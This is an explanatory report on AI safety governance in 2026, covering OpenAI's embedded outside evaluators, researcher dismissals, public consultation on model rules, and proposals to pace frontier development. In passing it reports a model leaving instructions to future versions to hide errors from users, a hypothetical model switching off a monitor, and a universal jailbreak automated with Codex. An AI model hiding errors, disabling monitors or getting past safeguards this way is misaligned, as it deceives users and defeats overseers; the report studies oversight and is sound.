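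Apollo's six-person team gets some unusually deep access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, lists relevant code and data, records of training runs that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and the chance to question versions of a model from partway through training. OpenAI had found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Apollo could use its access to check whether training had rewarded that kind of behaviour.

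Under the agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information looks bad. OpenAI may also redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the redaction affects readers' ability to assess that conclusion. The paper describes Apollo's rights to discuss the limits of its own work as an essential part of the agreement.

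The rules on conversations are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model once switched off a monitor and that nobody wrote it down. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This guards against publishing a false rumour, but could also keep a true account out of the report if the only evidence is an employee's memory.

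Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of access in the most detail. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction, since embedded evaluators are most useful for studying models that the public can't test. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

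OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee if talks with its contact and OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. This is an improvement for the committee, which otherwise depends on evidence from people who work for Altman. It will be able to compare what management tells it with an outside team's findings.

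### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI's pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce, which had no apparent reason to understate its own access, wrote that it is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees.

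Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. That could discourage the employees with the most uncomfortable things to report from speaking up. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to others and can get its official response to things they learn informally.

The pilots also cover narrow subjects. In October METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, with access to code and systems comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR covers less than that. Mowshowitz's most important objection is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

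Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also criticises OpenAI for giving each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is a hostile source, but Transluce and OpenAI confirm much of what it reports about limited access.

OpenAI says it agrees a scope with each assessor because different questions require different information and because it has to balance access against security and confidentiality. It also told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says assessors get "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

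This argument has some merit. A specialist with the right training records may learn more in six weeks than someone with staff-level access but no specific question. A fixed scope also lets readers know what the evaluators tried to establish. But Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and gave METR much broader access a month earlier. METR works with both companies, so its expertise can't explain the difference.

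ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the pilots to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement it signed in September. The pilots may well satisfy the accord's commitment to independent assessments. Altman's earlier promise was stronger. OpenAI could still keep it by widening the next phase, but it would be more honest to acknowledge that the current phase doesn't fulfill that promise.

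### Evaluators with other ties to OpenAI

OpenAI chose all four assessors, and some have other connections with it. Apollo has done joint research with the company, including work on training models not to scheme against their developers. That gives Apollo useful experience, but it may have to assess methods it helped test.

Goodfire seems closest to a contractor, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Rejecting that much money suggests some independence. Still, OpenAI would probably get the same technical help if it hired Goodfire, and calling Goodfire an assessor makes the outside scrutiny look broader than it is.

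OpenAI's published protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people who move between assessors and the company. Brundage and colleagues also call for cooling-off periods in both directions. Such moves are common because the field is small. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI.

### The three dismissed researchers

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, in which Balesni was also involved. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

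OpenAI's account has reached the public mainly second-hand. Сизов reports that the company dismissed several researchers for passing confidential information to METR's auditors. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was that they inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone for this, particularly if the information would help a competitor or an attacker.

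Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. They said Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies, but the company was still developing them during the inquiry. They also said Balesni had told his managers about his outside contacts and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

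Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information for an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules were at the time. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help whichever side is right, because without them a cautious employee will tell an evaluator as little as possible, and even a generous access agreement would then produce less information.

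The letter also urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for limiting outside evaluators. After the November announcement, all three said the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. Korbak called the original promise "an awkward overpromise". The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but their criticism of the pilots matches the terms that Apollo and Transluce have described. Balesni said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised them.

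### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test frontier models. They are more independent than many private evaluators because they don't rely on contracts from AI companies. But their access still depends largely on the companies' cooperation, and Politico reported in 2024 that companies were slow to cooperate after the Bletchley summit.

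OpenAI named both institutes among the outside testers of its o3 model in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). It said that third-party assessors received early versions of the model as well as final release candidates. It also said it reported testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decided which findings to include in them.

In its work on GPT-5.5, the British institute found a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that got around the model's safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The institute's experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that reused the method automatically. OpenAI described this worrying result in its own guide to evaluations.

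In another set of cyber tests, the British institute raised the limit on how much text models could process from 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest limit. A government tester with a small computing budget could therefore greatly underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

These are useful model tests, but they don't establish whether a company monitors its internal agents or tells its board about bad results.

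### Findings so far

The most informative work by outsiders at OpenAI came before the November pilots. Over the summer, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Six days was too short for three people to read the evidence themselves. A longer stay would help, but evaluators may have to rely on AI tools whenever there are thousands of pages of agent activity to check.

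In October, METR and Redwood Research reported monitoring weaknesses that no test of a released model would have been likely to find. Their findings are a good argument for letting outsiders examine internal safeguards.

It is less clear whether anyone has published findings under the new embedded arrangements. While discussing the value of outside evaluators in its November story, NPR mentioned a recent report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development, but did not say who wrote the report. If METR wrote it from inside Anthropic, it would be an early result of the October agreement.

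Transluce began its six weeks at OpenAI in early December, so it is unlikely to have findings before mid-January 2027. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks early that year, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. They have not settled the details.

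## Public consultation: on model behaviour and on company decisions

Outside evaluators can estimate how dangerous a model is, but they can't settle how much danger the public should accept in exchange for its benefits. OpenAI's 2023 call for "public consultation for major decisions" seemed to offer the public a say in such questions. Labs have since consulted several thousand people, but mostly on the narrower question of how a chatbot should behave.

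"Public input" can mean input on how a model behaves, such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice, or input on company decisions. Those decisions include whether to release a model that can break into well-protected computers, how fast to train the next model, whether to work for the military and what legal form to take. A company could let the public write every rule for its chatbot and still make all of those decisions alone.

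OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have run the best-known exercises on behaviour:

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | How the organisers combined the answers | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | Ten teams, each expected to involve at least 500 people | Tested ways for the public to set rules for AI | Each team used its own method | OpenAI formed a team to collect public input |
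| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 American adults, found by a survey company | Wrote rules for a chatbot and voted on them | Kept rules with strong support in both of two opinion groups | Anthropic added one principle to Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | Ranked possible answers to difficult prompts | Researchers and an AI model inferred new rules from the rankings | OpenAI adopted some changes to its rules for models |
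| Meta's forums with Stanford, 2023 to 2025 | 1,545, then 887, then 503 people, found by polling firms | Discussed chatbots and AI agents | Surveys before and after the discussions | Meta's summary of its forums names no change to an AI product |

The company kept the final say every time.

### One idea, from a participant to Claude

Anthropic's consultation is the easiest to follow from beginning to end. Anthropic trains Claude partly through Constitutional AI, in which the company writes a list of principles called the constitution. During training, a second model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and Anthropic uses these choices to reward Claude for giving the preferred kind of answer. In 2023 Anthropic's employees decided what went into the constitution, and the company wanted to find out whether the public could write one instead.

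For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample that resembled the American population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not let them balance it by race. Participants had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In earlier trials without this filter, people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

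The participants used Polis, an online tool for large group discussions. They voted to agree, disagree or pass on short statements about how an AI should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on public input into technology, removed all but 275, mostly because they were duplicate, nonsensical, abusive or irrelevant. Some removals required judgement. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a separate account of the exercise, gives the example of a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. The proposal did not belong in a chatbot's constitution because the company decides who may use its product.

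Three of the remaining statements were about disability. One participant wanted AI to be "accessible for people with disabilities", another wanted it to be "understanding" of them, and a third wanted it to be adaptable and flexible as well. Ideas like these had to pass a test of agreement to enter the constitution.

Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. For each statement, it estimated the share of each group that agreed, and multiplied the two shares:

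score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose that 95 per cent of the larger group agreed with a statement, but only 50 per cent of the smaller one did. Because the larger group had almost twice as many members, nearly 80 per cent of all participants would agree. But the statement would score only 0.475, below the cut-off of 0.723. With two groups, a statement could pass only if at least 72.3 per cent of each agreed with it.

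The organisers merged the three disability statements into a single training instruction to choose the answer that showed the most understanding of disabled people and adapted best to their needs. Anthropic then trained two small models that were identical except for their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. The first attempts rewarded harmlessness too heavily, and one model responded to the message "hey" by apologising for its harmful previous responses.

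After Anthropic corrected this, the two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was particularly large for disability. It was also more willing to answer some controversial questions with evidence. For example, it explained why scientists think the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer. None of the tests directly measured how faithfully either model followed its constitution.

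When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on disability to Claude's real constitution. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* credits the public exercise for the addition and says most of the constitution's principles had not changed since May 2023.

In this rare case, an outsider can trace a change in a major AI product back to statements by members of the public, though the change is small. About half the ideas in the public constitution, including a strong emphasis on balanced and objective information, had no counterpart in Anthropic's own. Anthropic had told participants that it would use their rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". It did so in the experimental model, but a participant could reasonably have expected more of their rules to reach Claude.

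### Which disagreements disappear

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the exercise points towards a more democratic way to train models, but cautions that it involves "a kind of rule by the majority".

The scoring method partly addresses this objection, because the larger group cannot outvote the smaller one. But it protects only a minority that the software identifies as a group. If a tenth of each group belonged to the same religious minority, and its members all opposed a rule that everyone else supported, the rule would score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and pass easily.

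The method also favours rules that hardly anyone would dispute. The starting statements included one that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and one that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither got enough support across the two groups, so the public constitution leaves this disputed question open. Huang and colleagues found that votes on most statements were lopsided, and they treat this as a hopeful sign of common ground. That is partly fair, but many of the statements were close to "AI should be kind", which few people oppose.

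The accepted rules can also conflict. The public wanted the model to be as helpful as possible and also to avoid harm, but nobody asked participants which should take priority when a user requests something risky. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI had started its own experiments a few months earlier. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". But the ten $100,000 grants the company offered covered only model behaviour, which it could test by comparing different versions of a model. Applicants could choose questions such as when an assistant should offer emotional support, or how it should describe the views of public figures. OpenAI added that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions".

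A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports their results, which are more useful as lessons about consultation than as instructions for a chatbot. One team drafted guidelines that got over 72 per cent support from Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, even on vaccine information. But in every one of its sessions, a few people thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions. Another team let participants show how strongly they felt by spreading voting tokens across many statements.

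Several teams found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. A company that consults the public once and relies on the answer for years may therefore be following opinions people no longer hold.

After the grants, OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. By early 2025 it was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and its proposed rules. It published the results of a survey of similar size that August.

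The survey concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, but participants did not have to read it. They saw prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the participants and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

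The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained the ranking model on human preference data. Its rankings may therefore have matched participants' because it had learned what people like, even where the Model Spec was vague or implied a different ranking.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, suggested changes and tested whether they would bring the Model Spec closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

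OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and product changes already in progress. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of "principle or feasibility". It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules, so the public has the least influence over the rules that take priority over the others.

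Some kind of review makes sense because participants considered each prompt in isolation, and an answer that looks harmless to one person might help somebody manipulate millions. But OpenAI could have had outsiders review the proposals, or published a reason for each rejection. To its credit, it released its data, so other researchers can check whether its proposals match what people said.

### Meta's forums

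Meta has done more than the others to let people discuss a question before they answer it. For its October 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in taking part, and 1,545 did.

Participants met in small video groups over a weekend, where software managed the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak. They considered 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each, on matters such as whether a chatbot should remember past conversations or whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with it. Experts answered the groups' questions. Participants and a control group of 1,108 people who did not join the discussions completed the same survey before and after. This helped the researchers separate the effect of the discussions from other changes in opinion.

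*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in all four countries became more positive about AI. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in the United States and from 65.8 to 74.6 per cent in Spain. This may be because participants understood AI better, or because the materials presented it favourably. An outside advisory committee vetted the materials, which makes the second explanation less likely, but Meta chose the countries and decides which topics suit a forum.

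The later forums were about AI agents. The questions for October 2024 included how agents should give users "proactive, personalized experiences", according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. In November 2025 Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta for a forum in India and the United States. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* announced it as an effort to put "everyday people at the center of decisions about AI agents". But one of the guiding questions listed in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* was where users see the most value in agents, which a company selling agents would want to know anyway.

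It is hard to tell what the forums have changed. Meta credits an earlier one, on bullying in its virtual worlds, with helping to produce a tool that detects and mutes abusive speech. The company names no comparable result from the forums on AI, though it says that public input can take time to influence long-term decisions. The forums may also benefit people outside Meta. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) explains that Meta publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them.

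### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's change of corporate form is the best test of whether a lab will consult the public on a major company decision. The decision affected who controlled one of the world's most powerful AI companies, and it took almost a year, so OpenAI had plenty of time to ask the public.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive a large shareholding to fund charitable work. In April 2025 OpenAI convened a Nonprofit Commission, which was a real consultation with outside advisers and a published report. But it covered how the nonprofit should spend its money, while the main dispute was over whether the nonprofit should keep control of the company.

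Others raised that question uninvited. In April 2025 the coalition Not For Private Gain published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. A separate coalition of California charities and community groups pressed the state's attorney general to protect the assets OpenAI had built up as a charity. Musk's lawsuit against the company was also under way.

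Unlike the letter writers, the attorneys general supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to block the restructuring. On May 5, 2025, after talks with both offices and with civic leaders, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Negotiations continued until October, when the states accepted a revised plan that lets the nonprofit appoint the company's directors and halt a dangerous release.

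Even with the states' conditions, Not For Private Gain considers the restructuring "a major loss for the public", partly because OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. The cap would have mattered most if the company became enormously powerful, because it would have limited the influence investors gained. In return, the nonprofit got a stake in the company that the coalition valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026.

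A company consults people when it asks them a question and considers their answers before it decides. OpenAI did that with its philanthropy. On the question of control, it changed its mind under outside pressure, after it had announced a plan and met resistance from officials who could take it to court.

Nobody can tell what the letters would have achieved alone, because the attorneys general could have blocked the plan whatever OpenAI thought of the arguments. OpenAI could reply that it also listened to civic leaders, and that the public should want companies to change their plans after criticism. It may well have found some of the criticism persuasive.

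In some ways the pressure was more democratic than any of the surveys, because voters elect the attorneys general of both states, while a company's researchers answer only to their employer. The result was also far more consequential than a new principle in a chatbot's constitution. But the attorneys general negotiated the final terms in private, so the public could not comment on drafts. This route is also mostly unavailable at other labs because they did not begin as charities.

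### Release, pace and military work

None of the consultations on model behaviour asked whether a company should train or release a particular model, so none could have bound a company on that question. No well-known consultation has done so. OpenAI's announcements about Astra describe tests, expert assessments and internal decisions, but mention no role for the public. Google dropped its weapons pledge without openly saying so.

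Huang and colleagues warned that their method did not cover "organizational or governance decisions", and that it could do harm by distracting people from the need for public input on those decisions. A company could cause this distraction without intending to. If it has surveyed 1,000 people about how its chatbot should behave, it can truthfully say that it consults the public, and many listeners will assume that the consultation covers more important things.

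Companies can bind themselves to outsiders' decisions. Meta, for example, has promised to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual social media posts. A lab could make a similar promise about one kind of release decision, and limit it to a trial period if it was worried about the result.

There is little public evidence of consultations in 2026. The latest forum on Meta's list, which the company updated in March, is the one from November 2025. The Collective Intelligence Project worked with that forum's organisers on its own survey of how much people trust AI agents. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in 2026 and calls it the "final authority" on how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic made it public partly to help people give useful feedback, but feedback gives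 people much less say than a vote would. It isn't clear how much the 2023 exercise influenced the new text.

### Could the public decide more?

Company decisions would be harder to put to the public than questions about a chatbot's behaviour, partly because it is difficult to find a representative group. The existing samples probably include too many people who already know and like AI. Anthropic's filter excluded anyone who had not followed the subject. In Meta's American sample, 59.5 per cent had used ChatGPT or something similar before the October 2023 forum began. Seven months earlier, 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, according to a Pew survey that Huang and colleagues cite. The technology was spreading quickly, but the forum probably attracted enthusiasts too. OpenAI's grant teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

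This bias matters more for company decisions. Enthusiasts and sceptics may well agree that a chatbot should be honest, but they are likely to disagree about whether to delay a powerful model. Better recruitment would help, especially of people who are rarely online or don't read English. Even a flawed sample is far more varied than the few executives who decide now, although the executives don't claim to speak for everybody.

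Critics may also object that ordinary people don't know enough, and a random panel indeed could not work out whether Astra can break into a secure browser. But a release decision also depends on a value judgement, such as whether a two-month delay is worth a modest reduction in the risk of a major cyberattack, and technical experts have no special authority on that. Evaluators could supply the estimates, and citizens could debate the trade-off with experts available to answer questions, as in Meta's forums. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* gives a more basic reason to consult the public: people whom a policy affects should have a say in its contents and be able to understand the reasons for it.

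Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A lab can't tell 1,000 members of the public exactly how its unreleased model attacks computers, and a listed company can't freely share plans that would move its share price. A small panel could hear sensitive evidence under a duty of confidentiality, as juries sometimes do. But the public would then have to trust the panel, and the company might still decide what evidence its members heard.

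Public consultation can also be too slow for release schedules. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. A forum may last only a weekend, but recruiting participants and preparing balanced materials take much longer. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* argues that this is a reason to collect public input faster, because companies are already deploying agents and decisions about them are "de facto being made" while everyone debates.

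Labs could avoid much of the trouble with secrecy and speed by consulting the public on their rules before any particular model is waiting for release. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, leaves open how small safeguards must make a risk to "sufficiently minimize" it. A public forum could spend months on that question without seeing any confidential test results. OpenAI would have to say beforehand what it would do with the answer, and repeat the consultation every year or two because opinions change. It was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, which would have been a good time to consult the public.

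## Cooperation between competitors

In the stop-and-assist clause of its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that nears AGI first, and to help it instead. This is probably the most demanding promise of cooperation that any lab has made. OpenAI has never announced a decision on whether to invoke the clause.

### What invoking the clause would take

The clause applies when a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

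The Charter doesn't name anyone to judge whether a project meets these conditions. The decision would probably fall to OpenAI Group's board, though the Safety and Security Committee could argue that it is a safety matter requiring the committee's approval. Whoever decided would have to estimate a rival's odds without seeing its unreleased models and without an agreed test for AGI. They would also have to conclude that OpenAI was behind. If OpenAI put a rival's chance at 55 per cent and its own at 60, the rival would pass the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could say that it expected to reach AGI first. The Charter also gives no criteria for "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", so OpenAI could reject almost any rival on those grounds.

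Suppose OpenAI did decide that Anthropic qualified. To stop competing, it would presumably have to end the training runs with which it hoped to reach AGI. It isn't clear whether it would also have to stop selling ChatGPT. Assisting would be harder still:

- OpenAI could lend researchers to Anthropic or release them from their duties, but it couldn't make them work for a rival.
- It could offer computing power, but much of that comes through contracts with other companies, which might have to agree.
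- Its investors would lose much of what they had paid for, though OpenAI Group's directors could ignore that loss if this counted as a safety decision.

Handing over models or other material assets would need the OpenAI Foundation's written approval. Anthropic would also have to want the help.

OpenAI has said little about how it would do any of this. In 2023, it cited the clause as a feature of its structure that gave it good incentives, along with a cap on investors' returns that it has since removed. Altman's new principles left out the clause in April 2026. That same month, he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution is "for no one to have the ring", as Euronews reported. That view is hard to reconcile with the clause, under which OpenAI would help one project build AGI.

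Some critics think the conditions have already been met. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an argument that OpenAI should step aside for Anthropic, because Anthropic prioritises safety "in a way that OpenAI has not". The argument makes a reasonable case that Anthropic meets the safety condition, although Anthropic weakened that case in February 2026 by dropping its own promise to pause. The argument doesn't establish that Anthropic is closer to AGI. The clause seems to have been written for a race with one clear leader, but Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

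### Cooperation so far

Labs have cooperated more readily where they could do so without losing their position. Four of them founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Sharing this information can help a lot, because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share, and the agreement doesn't oblige anyone to hold a model back.

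In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. For some tests they relaxed the usual external safeguards. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, while o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did well. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. A competitor has more reason than a friendly reviewer to look hard for faults. But all the models were already on sale, so the results couldn't delay a release.

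A third effort concerned models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. A new design might be smarter or cheaper but do more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read, and if one lab adopted it, the others would be under pressure to follow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called the monitoring of models' written reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

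Before OpenAI dismissed him, Mikita Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to limit less monitorable AI designs. According to Korbak and colleagues, he discussed the work with OpenAI board members and senior executives and believed they supported it. They also wrote that The Information's article about such designs at OpenAI had undermined the work. No company appears to have announced a limit of this kind. OpenAI may have given the work to someone else, but dismissing the person in charge of it can't have helped.

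### From a staff letter to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In June 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, argued for a coordinated slowdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they wanted labs to be able to verify that their global rivals had slowed, so that nobody could use the slowdown "to jump ahead in secret".

Employees of several labs followed in July with a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI alone, and credit Jasmine Wang with coining "pacing" in this sense. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI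 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

The companies' leaders took up the idea on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used the employees' phrase for a three-step plan. The first step is embedded evaluators. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

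Amodei doesn't want a halt. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the second step as a possible set of checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to demonstrate particular safety properties before continuing. Companies could also limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training run, or the use of AI to improve AI.

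*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit him to anything. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

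### Why agreeing is easier than slowing down

In a simple example of the difficulty, companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same goes for B. They both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each company still gains a point by breaking its word. A penalty of more than one point for racing would solve it by making slowing the better choice for each company,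 whatever the other does.

Now suppose the companies come to believe that any race is dangerous, and that the danger takes 2 points from each of them whether one or both race. If both slow down, each still gets 3. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets −1. If both race, each gets 0. Each company now wants to slow down if the other does, but still wants to race if the other races.

A's choice then depends on how likely it thinks B is to slow down. If that probability is *q*, A can expect 3*q* − (1 − *q*), or 4*q* − 1, from slowing down and 2*q* from racing, so slowing is better when *q* is above one half. Outside evaluators who could confirm that B had slowed would raise *q*, which is why Amodei describes his first step as the key to verifying the others.

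Real labs face more than one competitor, and each has to trust all of them at once. They also don't have equal chances. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with a two-player race that allows for this. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and doubt about whether the prize exists. There are four possible results:

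- Both players pause.
- Both race.
- Both would like to pause but fear that the other won't.
- The leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up.

In the preprint's model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its chip supply doesn't make it stop.

### What antitrust law forbids

Antitrust law might bar even companies that trusted each other from making an agreement. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most other collaborations under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

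A court might regard a promise to slow development as a restriction on output. If restricting output were the promise's only purpose, Holland & Knight think a safety justification would be unlikely to make it lawful. They cite one discouraging precedent for the labs from 1978, in which a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

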